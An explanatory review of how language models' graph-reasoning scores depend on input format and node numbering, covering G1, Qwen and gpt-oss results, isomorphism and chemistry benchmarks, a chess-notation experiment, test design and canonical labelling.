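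gpt-oss-120B also scores high on sorted edge lists, but it loses much less than G1-7B when the graph is given as a matrix. In breadth-first search, G1-7B fell from 99% on sorted edge lists to 34% on matrices, while gpt-oss-120B fell from 95% to 83%. In listing neighbours, both scored 100% on sorted edge lists, but G1-7B fell to 39% on matrices and gpt-oss-120B to 95%. This comparison is better evidence of specialization than the one with Qwen, because the two models start from about the same level.

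Why gpt-oss is steadier is less clear. Herbst and colleagues conclude that larger models appear more robust, but gpt-oss and Qwen differ in more than size. OpenAI developed one and Alibaba the other, so the training data and methods differ too. The gpt-oss models are also reasoning models and ran at their default medium reasoning effort in the experiments, so they could rewrite a matrix as a list before answering. On a single processor, gpt-oss-20B took 5.5 seconds per request and gpt-oss-120B took 32, compared with 1.2 for G1-7B.

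Comparisons within a model family come closer to isolating the effect of size. Among the untrained Qwen models, the syntax spread was almost the same at 3 and 7 billion parameters. It fell from 5.41 for gpt-oss-20B to 3.45 for gpt-oss-120B, but the larger model was also more accurate, and its 88% average leaves less room for scores to vary. Increasing size may well reduce the spread, but this experiment can't show by how much.

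Shuffling the edges also lowers gpt-oss-120B's accuracy on some tasks. It fell from 81% to 45% on maximum flow, which asks how much can pass through a network whose edges have limited capacities, and from 77% to 47% on shortest paths with weighted edges. These losses are as large as many of G1's, even though gpt-oss-120B had no graph training.

### How G1 can both transfer and lose

Guo and colleagues claim that G1's training transfers to other formats, while Herbst and colleagues conclude that specialized models excel mostly in the formats they trained on. These statements seem to conflict because they use different baselines. The first compares G1 with Qwen in the new format, and the second compares G1's performance in the new format with its performance in the old one.

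The five-task table supports both. G1-7B is ahead of Qwen in all 20 pairs of scores, even where it has lost more than 80 points. On shortest path, for example, it scores 52 points lower with matrices than with sorted edge lists, but still 9 points above its base model. These results are better evidence for the transfer claim than the outside benchmarks that Guo and colleagues used, since those benchmarks also wrote graphs as pairs of nodes. Adjacency lists are a different data structure, and on four of the five tasks G1 kept most of its lead with them or came close to a perfect score.

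Some of that lead may have little to do with graphs. Qwen scored below 10% on breadth-first search in all four columns of the table, possibly because it gave the wrong kind of answer. Training could have corrected that for every format at once.

Topological sort is harder to explain that way. Qwen2.5-7B solved 29% of problems given as sorted edge lists, so it must have been able to produce the right kind of answer. It solved only 5% when given adjacency lists with the neighbours in random order. G1-7B scored 74% with edge lists and 56% with adjacency lists. Training on edge lists therefore raised accuracy by 45 points in that format and by 51 points with adjacency lists.

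However, training on one format doesn't always transfer to others. Transfer was close to zero for counting edges in adjacency lists and negative for finding degrees in doubled edge lists. G1-7B detected cycles 45% of the time from matrices, no better than Qwen's 48%. Herbst and colleagues write in their abstract that fine-tuning "may increase" sensitivity to structure and format, but they omit the "may" in their introduction. The cautious version fits the results better, because training made G1 less sensitive to shuffling on some tasks and much more sensitive to doubling on others.

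These results all come from one training recipe applied to two small models. If the graphs arrive as adjacency lists, G1-7B is usually a better choice than Qwen2.5-7B, except for counting edges. If the user can choose the format, G1 should get a plain edge list with each edge written once and each node's edges kept together.

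## What does a model learn when all its training graphs look alike?

All 100,000 of G1's training questions gave the graph as an edge list, so whatever G1 does with a graph given as a matrix must come from its base model or from how it learned to handle edge lists.

### One training score, many possible methods

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the training questions. If x₁ to x_N are the training prompts, y₁ to y_N the right answers and f the model, the loss has the general form

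L(f) = [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(x_N), y_N)] / N.

This formula includes only the training prompts. If two methods f and h respond to all of them in the same way, then L(f) = L(h), however much the methods differ on other text. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, because the evidence fits several hypotheses and doesn't show which one is right. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, since the model is rewarded only on training questions.

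For example, a model could count the edges in the graph with 19 nodes and 33 edges by working out which nodes share an edge and counting each pair once, or by just counting opening brackets. Both methods give 33 on an edge list, so training on edge lists rewards them equally. On an adjacency list with one pair of brackets per node, the first method still gives 33, but counting brackets gives 19. On a list that includes every edge twice, counting brackets gives 66. Nobody has shown that G1 counts brackets, but training on edge lists couldn't have ruled it out.

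Herbst and colleagues warn that a network may learn "positional or formatting regularities" instead of the graph's structure. They also note that a model that had correctly learned the intended algorithm would give consistent answers however the nodes were renamed, even without being trained for consistency.

The argument shows that training on edge lists does not determine how a model will behave on other formats. It does not show that the model will do badly on them, since the base model saw many formats in pretraining and may retain what it learned. When graphs were given as adjacency lists, G1 kept its whole gain in breadth-first search but failed to count edges, and the argument is equally compatible with both results. It also does not show that models prefer shortcuts, because that depends on which method is easier to learn from a given starting point.

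The kind of training also matters. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions can rule out some shortcuts because it penalizes a model whose written steps differ from the example, even if its final answer is right. G1's reinforcement learning scored only the final answer. But worked solutions for edge lists still don't specify how a model should read a matrix.

### The bipartite shortcut

The same reasoning applies to anything all the training graphs have in common, including the way they number their nodes. The clearest case in Erdős is bipartite graphs, whose nodes are split into two sides with edges only between the sides, like workers and the jobs they can do. A matching is a set of edges that share no nodes, so each worker has at most one job and each job at most one worker. A maximum matching has as many edges as possible. Herbst and colleagues found that in the Erdős questions that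 ask for a maximum matching, the nodes on one side are always numbered 1 to x and those on the other x + 1 to n.

Here is a small graph numbered in that style:

```
(1, 4), (1, 5), (2, 4), (3, 5), (3, 6)
```

The sides are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. A solver that couldn't rely on the numbering would have to find them by following the edges. Nodes 4 and 5 must be opposite node 1, nodes 2 and 3 must then be on node 1's side, and node 6 must be opposite node 3. A model that has learned the pattern can skip these steps, because the first number in every pair comes from one side and the second from the other. It only has to choose one pair for each first number without repeating a second number. The pairs (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 6) do that and form the maximum matching.

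Now rename nodes 1 to 6 as 5, 2, 4, 1, 3 and 6, and sort the list again:

```
(1, 2), (1, 5), (3, 4), (3, 5), (4, 6)
```

The graph has the same shape, but the sides are now {2, 4, 5} and {1, 3, 6}, and node 4 appears as both a first and a second number. The old rule allows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 6), which isn't a matching because it uses node 4 twice. The right answer is (1, 2), (3, 5) and (4, 6).

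A random renaming almost always removes the clue, except in very small graphs. For a connected graph with three nodes on each side, one in ten renamings keeps the sides in separate blocks of numbers. With ten nodes on each side, about one in 92,000 does.

Herbst and colleagues report that performance on this task drops once relabelling breaks up the blocks. They conclude that training can teach a model the pattern as a rule of thumb. Their reordering results, which they don't connect to this conclusion, suggest that the rule also depends on the order of the text. The table gives G1-3B's accuracy (in %) before and after a full shuffle that leaves every node's number unchanged.

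| Task | Edge list, sorted → shuffled | Adjacency list, sorted → shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 91 → 94 | 98 → 98 |
| Listing a node's neighbours | 95 → 75 | 100 → 96 |
| Maximum-weight matching | 25 → 24 | 23 → 22 |
| Bipartite maximum matching | 73 → 15 | 40 → 6 |

The shuffle keeps all the lower numbers on one side, so a model that used only the numbers to find the sides should do about as well as before. But it swaps the two nodes in many pairs, so a node's position in a pair no longer shows which side it is on. In a sorted adjacency list, the lines for one side all come before the lines for the other, and shuffling mixes them up. Extra searching can't explain much of the loss with adjacency lists, because each node's neighbours stay together and the other three tasks barely change.

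This doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut. A sorted list may also make it easier to track which nodes a matching has used, and the base model, Qwen2.5-3B, also fell from 11% to 1% on shuffled adjacency lists. Still, much of the training gain depended on order. Graph training raised accuracy on bipartite matching from 14% to 79% in the training format, but only from 1% to 15% on shuffled edge lists and from 1% to 6% on shuffled adjacency lists.

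### Ten numberings of the same graph

Herbst and colleagues tested relabelling on every task by giving each graph ten random numberings and comparing the average accuracy with accuracy on the original numbering. Some tasks were clearly sensitive to relabelling, and the G1 models were more sensitive than the Qwen models. The paper shows the size of each change only as a shade in a heat map, but it describes a noticeable decline on several tasks in the easiest group, especially for G1 and gpt-oss.

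The gpt-oss models also lost accuracy after relabelling, even though they had no dedicated graph training and can't have learned Erdős's numbering patterns from its training set. Some of the original numberings may make the questions easier for any model. A drop in G1's accuracy after relabelling is therefore not always a sign of something it learned in graph training.

The second measurement seems to contradict the first. For tasks with numerical answers, Herbst and colleagues looked at how far a model's ten answers were from one another. For each graph, they took

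spread = (largest answer − smallest answer) / (range of answers for that task)

and averaged it over all the graphs. A spread of 0 means that the model gave the same answer for all ten numberings. By this measure the Qwen models were generally the more sensitive ones, and graph training reduced sensitivity. When the paper's abstract states that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to relabelling, it is relying on this result.

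An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the answers to a task range from 0 to 20, and the right answer for one graph is 12. The base model answers 9 for the original numbering. Its answers for ten relabelled versions range from 6 to 16, and one is right. Its spread is 10/20 = 0.5. The graph-trained model answers 12 for the original numbering, 12 for five of the relabelled versions and 13 for the other five. Its spread is 1/20 = 0.05, a tenth of the base model's. But relabelling lowers its accuracy from 100% to 50%, while the base model's accuracy rises from 0% to 10%.

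An answer of 13 counts as completely wrong for accuracy but only as a small disagreement in the spread. The spread also compares the random numberings only with one another, so it doesn't measure any drop in performance between the original numbering and the random ones. A model that answered 12 for the original and 13 for all ten random numberings would have a spread of 0. The calculation probably leaves out bipartite matching, because a matching is a set of edges, not a number.

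Models usually had a smaller spread on the tasks they were better at. Herbst and colleagues therefore conclude that graph training makes models more consistent mainly because it makes them more accurate, and that it doesn't produce invariance in general. That seems right, since correct answers to the same numerical question always agree. To find out whether training adds consistency beyond what accuracy explains, we would have to compare the models at equal accuracy, for example only on graphs that both got wrong.

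The exceptions come from the hardest group of tasks. On some of these, G1's answers varied less than Qwen's even though its accuracy was not meaningfully better. The spread of answers can't show whether G1 had learned a consistent but incomplete method, which would be a step towards invariance, or had learned what a typical answer looks like and gave something close to it every time.

### Twelve new problems

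A model that learned general graph skills from edge lists might be able to use them on problems it has never practised. Herbst and colleagues tested this with twelve spectral tasks on 100 graphs from the Erdős test set. The sample answers repeat the graphs as lists of edges, so these were new problems in a familiar format.

Spectral tasks involve eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a matrix M are the numbers λ for which Mv = λv for some vector v that isn't all zeros. One matrix used for graphs is the Laplacian, which has each node's degree on the diagonal, −1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, and 0 elsewhere. For the four-node graph with a triangle and a tail, its eigenvalues are 0, 1, 3 and 4. The second smallest, here 1, is the algebraic connectivity, which measures how well connected the graph is. Deleting the edge from node 3 to node 4 splits the graph into two pieces, changes the eigenvalues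 to 0, 0, 3 and 3, and lowers the algebraic connectivity to 0.

The table gives the average percentage error at each level of difficulty, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 100.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.0 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| G1-3B | 30.3 | 55.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.7 | 50.1 | 51.3 |
| G1-7B | 20.8 | 49.6 | 40.0 |

Graph training made little difference, apart from an 11-point improvement for the larger model on the hard tasks. Almost all of that improvement came from one of the three hard tasks, eigenvector centrality, which measures how important a node is. G1-7B's error on that task was 48, compared with 80 for Qwen2.5-7B.

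Even that improvement isn't impressive next to a very simple baseline. Herbst and colleagues also divided each model's average error by the error of always guessing the mean:

relative error = (model's average error) / (average error of guessing the mean).

A value below 1 means that the model did better than this guess. On eigenvector centrality, G1-7B scored 0.99, so training brought it only to the level of the guess. Over the twelve tasks, G1-7B beat the guess on six and Qwen2.5-7B on four, but two of G1-7B's six were at 0.99. Compared directly by relative error, each model was better on six tasks. On natural connectivity, a measure of a network's robustness, G1-7B's error was 15 times that of the guess and Qwen2.5-7B's about 12 times. (The comparison is slightly harsh, because the mean comes from the true answers, which a model answering one question at a time never sees.)

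G1-7B's best score, 0.58, was for counting the components, or separate pieces, of a graph. Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.57. But Erdős already includes a task for counting connected components, so G1-7B did best on a problem that was hardly new to it.

Herbst and colleagues read a tenth of the models' written answers and found that the models often began with a proper derivation, then fell back on rules of thumb as the calculation became harder. In one example, G1-7B had to find the algebraic connectivity of a graph with 25 nodes. It defined the right matrix, identified the graph as disconnected, and inferred that the value would be "close to 0". It then reported a calculated value of about 0.2, although the value for any disconnected graph is exactly 0. In another example, it set out the steps for calculating the Estrada index, gave the answer 54.24, and added that this value was only illustrative.

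A third answer did carry out a derivation, on a graph with five nodes. G1-7B wrote the adjacency matrix correctly but gave the nodes' degrees as 4, 3, 3, 3 and 1 instead of 4, 3, 3, 4 and 2. The same model correctly answered 97% of the direct questions about degree in Erdős. One example can't establish a pattern, but this error is what we would expect if a model had learned to answer questions about degree without learning to use degrees reliably as a step in solving other problems.

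The failures mainly show that training on 50 tasks in one format didn't give G1 a general ability to calculate with graphs. But they aren't strong evidence of shortcuts, because finding the eigenvalues of a matrix with 25 rows takes a lot of arithmetic, and a small model could interpret the graph correctly and still get the answer wrong.

### Format specialization

Before G1 was built, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) described a related kind of narrowing, which they called format specialization, in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They trained mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every training answer was either "True" or "False". During this training, they also tested the model on unrelated tasks, each with one worked example in the prompt to show the expected kind of answer.

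The model soon began to answer "True" or "False" whatever the task. When asked to summarize a report about a motor race, for example, it replied "True". After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False", and after 500 steps, more than 99% of its English-to-German translations were too.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model learned the format before the task itself. They made a second version of the training data by shuffling the answers at random among the questions, so all a model could learn from it was to say "True" or "False". They then compared the gradients from the two versions, which determine how training changes the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The cosine similarity between the gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, was close to 1 at the start and about 0.2 after 400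 steps. So at first the real data changed the model in almost the same way as the shuffled data, and the content of the task began to matter later.

A data set with only two possible answers is an extreme case, and later work found weaker effects elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 on five language tasks, one at a time. Models trained to classify text by choosing from a few labels usually failed at writing summaries or questions. In other settings, format specialization was "less pronounced", and models trained to write text could generally still classify it.

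Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, measured the same asymmetry. After training on classification, models scored an average of 61.4% lower on writing tasks than without that training. Training on writing tasks changed classification scores by 0.3%, which was not statistically significant.

Part of the asymmetry comes from how both studies scored classification. Yang and colleagues took whichever permitted label the model gave the highest probability, so the model couldn't answer in the wrong format, even if it would have written a whole paragraph when generating freely. Sun and Dredze used a similar method and acknowledge that it makes it easier for models to keep their classification scores. They add that their base models were only guessing on these tasks and so had little skill to lose.

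### Answers and inputs

These studies mostly measured specialization to an output format, where a model keeps giving the kind of answer it was trained to give. Graph experiments change the input format but usually ask for the same kind of answer. The answer to a shortest-path question is a list of nodes whether the graph is given as an edge list or a matrix, so specializing in writing such lists does not hurt a model when the encoding changes.

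Specialization to an input format is a different problem, in which a model treats new text as though it followed the layout of its training data. G1-7B, for example, appears to count every pair, even in a list that gives each edge twice. The two kinds of specialization can occur together, as when the ChatGPT model trained on adjacency lists answered a yes-or-no question about a lettered graph with "A -> E".

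Sun and Dredze also tested input formats by giving trained models three kinds of prompt, each with four worked examples. One used the same layout as the training data, another put the task into ordinary instructions, and a third gave only the raw input and output. The models did about equally well with the training layout and the instructions, and worst with the raw version. Those low scores may have little to do with specialization, since only the worked examples showed what the task was.

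They also trained copies of a small model, OLMo-1B, taken from different points in its pretraining. Matching the test prompt to the training layout mattered much more for the early copies. Later copies performed better with ordinary instructions. This suggests that a model's flexibility about input comes largely from pretraining, and that training on one layout doesn't necessarily destroy it.

For graphs, this result applies most directly to changes in the text around the edges. Sun and Dredze reworded the prompt but did not rearrange the data inside it, so their experiment is closer to putting an edge list into JSON, which G1-3B also handled well, than to replacing the list with a matrix.

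## What does a score in one format say about a model's ability?

A benchmark that uses one format for every graph, like a training set that does the same, can't separate a model's graph skills from its handling of that format. The score can be too high because the model relied on a clue that other tests wouldn't contain, as G1 may have done with its bipartite graphs. It can also be too low because the model has the skill but doesn't use it in that format. An experiment on isomorphic graphs illustrates the first error well, and an experiment on chess may illustrate the second.

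### Recognising a graph under new names

A model that treats node names as arbitrary should recognise a graph after its nodes are renamed. *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B could tell if two graphs were isomorphic.

In 400 pairs, the two graphs were not isomorphic. These graphs had 8 to 15 nodes. In 300 of the pairs, the graphs differed in the number of nodes, the number of edges or both. In the other 100, they had the same numbers of nodes and edges and the same list of degrees, as do a ring of six nodes and a graph made of two separate triangles. Another 400 pairs each contained a random graph of 5, 10, 15 or 20 nodes and a copy with its nodes randomly renamed, so the right answer was always "isomorphic".

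The researchers wrote every pair of graphs as edge lists, as adjacency matrices and as an "edge index", the paired lists of endpoints used in PyG code. They used either a bare question or longer instructions with a definition of isomorphism and a warning that node names are arbitrary. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and prompt | Non-isomorphic pairs, all formats | Copies, edge list | Copies, edge index | Copies, matrix |
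|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, bare | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructed | 91.5–99.8 | 11.2 | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bare | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, bare | 97.5–99.5 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructed | 98.2–100 | 31.5 | 39.2 | 4.5 |

On the non-isomorphic pairs alone, all three models look nearly perfect. But a program that printed "non-isomorphic" without reading the graphs would get 400 out of 400 on those pairs and 0 out of 400 on the copies. More generally, if a model ignores the graphs and answers "isomorphic" a fraction p of the time, it gets 1 − p of the first group right and p of the second. The average of the two is

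[(1 − p) + p] / 2 = 50%,

whatever p is. Gemini's average is 50.0% or 50.1% in every condition, so these answers contain almost no sign that it compared the graphs. The best average is 68.7%, for Llama with the edge index and the longer instructions.

An average above 50% can still overstate a model's ability, because the model can reject most of the non-isomorphic pairs just by counting. The look-alike pairs are a harder test. The paper's totals imply that GPT-4o-mini, with matrices and the longer instructions, called at least 30 of the 100 look-alike pairs isomorphic. It called only 18% of the true copies isomorphic. The longer instructions evidently made the model more willing to answer "isomorphic" but no better at telling which pairs were.

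Llama's best result is more impressive. The model recognised 157 of the 400 copies and wrongly accepted only 7 of the non-isomorphic pairs. Only 100 of the copies had five nodes, so at least 57 of those it recognised had 10 or more.

The experiment has large gaps, most of which Thushalika and colleagues acknowledge. They never showed a model the same graph twice without renaming it. If Gemini would have called even identical graphs non-isomorphic, its errors came from defaulting to one answer, not from the renaming. The longer prompt also required a one-word reply, and neither prompt asked for written reasoning, although matching two 20-node graphs takes a person many steps. The models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026. The results are strong evidence that a test with only one kind of pair can be worthless, but they provide little evidence about what language models can do when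 they can write out their reasoning.

### Tests with room to reason

A test can remove the benefit of a default answer by asking the model which node in one graph corresponds to which node in another. Dai, Qu and colleagues (2024) did this with pairs of isomorphic graphs in *How Do Large Language Models Understand Graph Patterns?* On graphs with 25 to 35 nodes, GPT-4o succeeded 94% of the time with edge lists and never with adjacency lists. Claude 3 Opus scored 100% with edge lists and 20% with adjacency lists. Depending on which format a researcher tried, they would have concluded that both models could solve the problem or that GPT-4o couldn't solve it at all.

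The high scores may not reflect much graph reasoning. Dai and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-4o and Claude mostly compared the two edge lists directly. If the edges were still in the same order after the renaming, a model could find the matching by lining up the lists pair by pair. That would explain why GPT-4o did as well on the largest graphs as on the smallest.

The early reasoning model o1-mini usually compared the nodes' degrees instead, which is closer to a real method for matching graphs, but it scored only 32% on the large edge lists. On small graphs, which model scored higher depended on the format. GPT-4o led 94% to 66% with edge lists, while o1-mini led 77% to 30% with adjacency lists.

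Chemistry offers a similar test, because a molecule is a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Chemists often write molecules in SMILES, a text code in which one molecule has many valid strings. Ethanol, for example, can be CCO or OCC. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, gave models two randomly ordered strings for the same molecule and asked them to match the atoms. GPT-4o got none right. The reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort, got 52% right and matched molecules with up to 24 atoms. So at least one model could recognise a relabelled graph by mid-2025, though not reliably.

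Some of this success still came from the text. The score rose to 69% when both strings followed the canonical rules after a random starting atom, probably because the strings shared long identical stretches. The researchers also asked for the shortest path between two marked atoms. o3-mini answered 89% of these questions correctly with canonical strings, but its performance fell by about 40% with random ones. The canonical strings always began at one of the two marked atoms, so the model could often infer the distance from the position of the other.

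Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in other models with a more recent benchmark, *MolecularIQ*. They tested 38 open-weight models and argue that the choice of string shouldn't matter to a model that truly reasons over structure, so a drop in score on non-canonical strings would indicate memorised patterns. The ten best models all did worse when the strings listed the atoms in a random order, and when they spelled out the single and double bonds of aromatic rings instead of using the usual shorthand. The second drop is weaker evidence of memorisation, because the model has to work out which rings are aromatic.

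The same benchmark has a better way to detect lucky or superficial answers, which is to pair most counting questions with a question about which atoms in the same molecule are involved. A model may guess "two rings" correctly, but it is unlikely to guess all the atoms in both. The best model, gpt-oss-120B at high reasoning effort, scored 46.8% on counting and 42.5% on locating, so most of its correct counts were probably based on the structure. ChemDFM-R, a model specialised for chemistry, scored 12.9% on counting and only 2.8% on locating, so even its low counting score exaggerates how well it reads molecules.

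Reasoning models are still sensitive to how much text they have to read. When *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) described the same graphs at increasing length, accuracy fell consistently. In a separate test, most models scored below 50% on graphs with more than 120 nodes. A good score on short descriptions of small graphs may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy on long descriptions of the same graphs.

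### A chess game laid out in two ways

The moves of a chess game determine the position, so a game record, like a graph, can be written in different formats without changing what it describes. In an informal experiment, an AI safety researcher asked GPT-3.5-turbo to choose the next move in unfinished games. Some prompts gave all the moves so far in one block of standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nc3". Others gave the same moves one at a time in alternating chat messages, as if the user and the model were playing each other.

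Before any training, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% with the best prompt to just over 25% with the worst, excluding prompts that often produced something other than a chess move. A closely related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, continues text instead of holding a conversation. When it was given the game as a tournament record, only 0.1% of its moves as White and 0.25% as Black were illegal.

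The researcher then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-3.5-turbo on each kind of prompt, using the best of several moves that the model had proposed. Training largely removed the differences due to the wording of the instructions, but the differences between layouts remained. The illegal-move rates formed two distinct clusters, with lower rates for the copies trained on one-block prompts. These copies also tended to choose the same moves as one another. The copies trained on separate messages agreed with them less often than untrained one-block models did. A chess engine's ratings of the moves showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

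The researcher concluded that a fine-tuned model's performance in one format doesn't set a useful limit on what it can do in another. People who test models for dangerous abilities may therefore fine-tune a model, see a low score and conclude that the ability is absent, while someone who happens to try another format gets a much better result.

Other researchers thought this went too far. One replied that GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge amount of chess in standard notation and might just need more examples to play well in an unfamiliar layout. OpenAI's fine-tuning service may also have adjusted only a small number of added parameters, which would limit how much the model could learn. Another researcher pointed out that small changes to a fine-tuning setup often have large effects, whether or not they involve formatting.

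These objections seem right. The experiment shows only that one amount of one kind of training didn't close the gap. The researcher later accepted that format would probably stop mattering if the training data were good enough to teach the task from scratch. But people who test models rarely have data like that, so the practical warning still applies. The warning would be stronger if the chat model had matched its sibling's near-perfect legality in some format, but none of the copies did.

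In a later experiment, the same researcher trained GPT-4o-mini to label 256 tweets as positive or negative, using a different pair of code words for each set of copies. All the copies learned the task and could also do it in French. Their success on ordinary tweets hid a difference that appeared when the researcher asked for the opposite of the usual answer. Some copies trained with a sensible code (1 for positive and 0 for negative, or the words "Positive" and "Negative") managed this, but none of those that had learned to write 0 for positive, or "Horizontal" for positive and "Vertical" for negative, ever did.

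### Three explanations and how to test them

When a model does well in one format and badly in another, at least three explanations are possible. The model may have memorised patterns that occur only in the first format. It may have a real but partial skill, with a method that works in both formats but makes more mistakes on longer inputs. Or it may have a skill that it doesn't use when given the second format.

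Scores alone aren't enough to decide between them. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, points out that a language model can match a specialised model's answers without doing the same computation. It may be using knowledge from pretraining, for instance, or extra information that the other model didn't have. Rezaee also distinguishes preserving a graph's structure in the input from computing with it, and attributes the large swings that Fatemi and colleagues found to structure that the text failed to preserve. That can't be the whole explanation, because each of their encodings listed all the edges. The difference must have arisen in how the model read or used that information.

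Some changes to a test would produce different results under each explanation:

| Change to the test | Memorised pattern | Partial skill | Skill not brought out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break a regularity in the good format without adding work | Large drop | Little change | Little change |
| Change the syntax but not the amount of reading | Drop if the pattern depends on the syntax | Little change | Drop in unfamiliar syntax |
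| Add a few training examples in the bad format | Small gain | Small gain | Large gain |

In a fourth test, the model rewrites the graph from the bad format into the good one, and a program checks the result. A fresh copy of the model then answers the question from the rewritten graph. If accuracy returns to its usual level in the good format, the model could already read the bad format. That result doesn't show that its success in the good format comes from reasoning, so this test has to be combined with the first one in the table.

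The evidence from chess fits the third explanation fairly well. Separate messages add very little text to read, so we wouldn't expect a large difference between the layouts if the model's skill were only partial. GPT-3.5 also chose much better moves in games between strong players than in games between weak ones, even when the prompt asked for the best move. It seems to have adjusted its play to the level of the game, so a prompt can bring out less skill than the model has.

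Memorised game records could produce much of the same pattern. This could be tested by starting from positions reached by random legal moves, which are unlikely to appear in any record. The model's advantage with standard notation should mostly disappear if it relied on remembered games, but it should keep much of it if it could work out the position. The training experiment could also be repeated with 10, 100 and 1,000 examples per layout. Rapid improvement from the first few examples would suggest that the model already had the skill.

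### What a sound test reports

A good test presents every question in several formats and reports both the average score and how the answers to each question vary. Suppose two models each score 80% in four formats on the same 100 questions. Model A misses the same 20 questions every time, while model B misses a different 20 in each format.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
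| Accuracy in the worst format | 80% | 80% |
| Right in all four formats | 80% | 20% |
| Right in at least one format | 80% | 100% |

The first two rows don't distinguish between the models. The third measures how far a user can rely on a model when the format may change, and the fourth indicates what the model might be able to do in the right format. Both need a correction for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guessed at random in each format would be right in all four 6% of the time and in at least one 94% of the time. Questions with many possible answers, such as those that ask for the actual node matching, largely avoid this problem.

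Agreement is better measured by the share of answer pairs that match than by a count of the questions on which any answer changed. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model that gives the same response in all but one case is less sensitive than one that splits its responses evenly between two answers. The share of matching pairs captures this difference. Ten versions of a question give 45 pairs, of which 36 (80%) match if nine answers agree and one differs, but only 20 (44%) match if the answers split five and five.

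The worst case is harder to measure. Rezaee proposes the largest change in a model's output under any relabelling:

max over π of |f(x) − f(π(x))|,

where x is the graph, π is a relabelling and f is the model's output as a number. No one can try every relabelling of a 20-node graph, so in practice researchers take the worst of a sample. Herbst and colleagues used ten per graph. If 5% of the relabellings of a graph would make the model fail, ten random ones would miss all of them with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It would take 45 to have a 90% chance of finding one. The worst score in a sample can only stay the same or fall as the sample grows, so a report should say how many versions the researchers tried.

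Marking also has to work equally well in every format. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and concluded that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid marking, which rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. In the chemistry tests by Runcie and colleagues, DeepSeek R1's score rose from 24% to 50% when a more flexible program extracted its answers. But better marking won't remove every difference, since Bartmann and colleagues found that their top models usually gave answers that were the right type but wrong.

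*IsoBench* (2024) used part of a sound design for testing graph isomorphism. It had 64 isomorphic and 64 non-isomorphic pairs, and the two graphs in each pair had the same number of nodes and edges. A fuller test would use graphs of the same sizes throughout and give the model room to reason. It would include identical pairs, copies with only the edges shuffled, relabelled copies and non-isomorphic look-alikes, each written in several formats. A model that rejected identical pairs would be defaulting to "not isomorphic". If it accepted those but rejected the shuffled copies, the order of the edges would be the likely cause, and if it rejected only the relabelled copies, the cause would be the node names.

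## Can a model be made consistent across formats?

A user who wants the same answer for every version of a graph can convert each version to the same text before giving it to the model, or try to change how the model treats different texts. Converting the text takes little work and guarantees identical input. Changing the training or the network takes more work, but may help where no ordinary program can do the conversion.

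### One form for every graph

If software can read a graph's format, a short program can extract the edges and write them as a plain edge list, with the smaller number first in each pair and the pairs in numerical order. A matrix, a JSON file and a shuffled list of the same numbered graph then all become the same prompt. At temperature zero the same prompt gets the same answer, so the model is consistent across these formats regardless of what it has learned. Sorting would also recover the accuracy that G1-7B loses on shuffled lists, a loss Herbst and colleagues measured at 46 points for maximal independent set.

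Sorting can't remove differences in node names, because it uses the names to decide the order. The small graph with a triangle and a tail has 4,608 edge lists. Sorting reduces them to 12, one for each way of numbering the graph. If nodes 1 and 4 swap names, the model still receives a different prompt.

To merge those 12 lists into one, the program has to ignore the old numbers and choose new ones from the connections alone. This is called canonical labelling. The simplest method is to try all 24 numberings, write the sorted list for each, and keep the one that comes first in numerical order:

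```
(1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4), (2, 3)
```

The old node 3, which has the highest degree, is now node 1, and the end of the tail is node 4. Every renaming of the original graph leads to this same list.

A graph with 20 nodes has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ numberings, too many to try. Tools such as nauty and Bliss narrow the search by separating nodes by degree, then by their neighbours' degrees, and so on. When some nodes remain tied, the tools single out one of them and continue. This is fast for most graphs but can take much longer for some highly regular ones.

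The program also has to translate the node names in the question and the answer back. Symmetry can make the translation ambiguous. Nodes 1 and 2 of the small graph are interchangeable, so a question about node 1 could become a question about the new node 2 or the new node 3. The model might answer one correctly and the other wrongly, even though the text of the graph is the same. The program can prevent this by marking the node in the question before it computes the labelling.

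Thushalika and colleagues suggest canonical labelling as a safeguard but leave testing it to future work. For their task, deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic, it would make the model unnecessary, because two graphs are isomorphic exactly when their canonical forms match, and the labelling program can check that.

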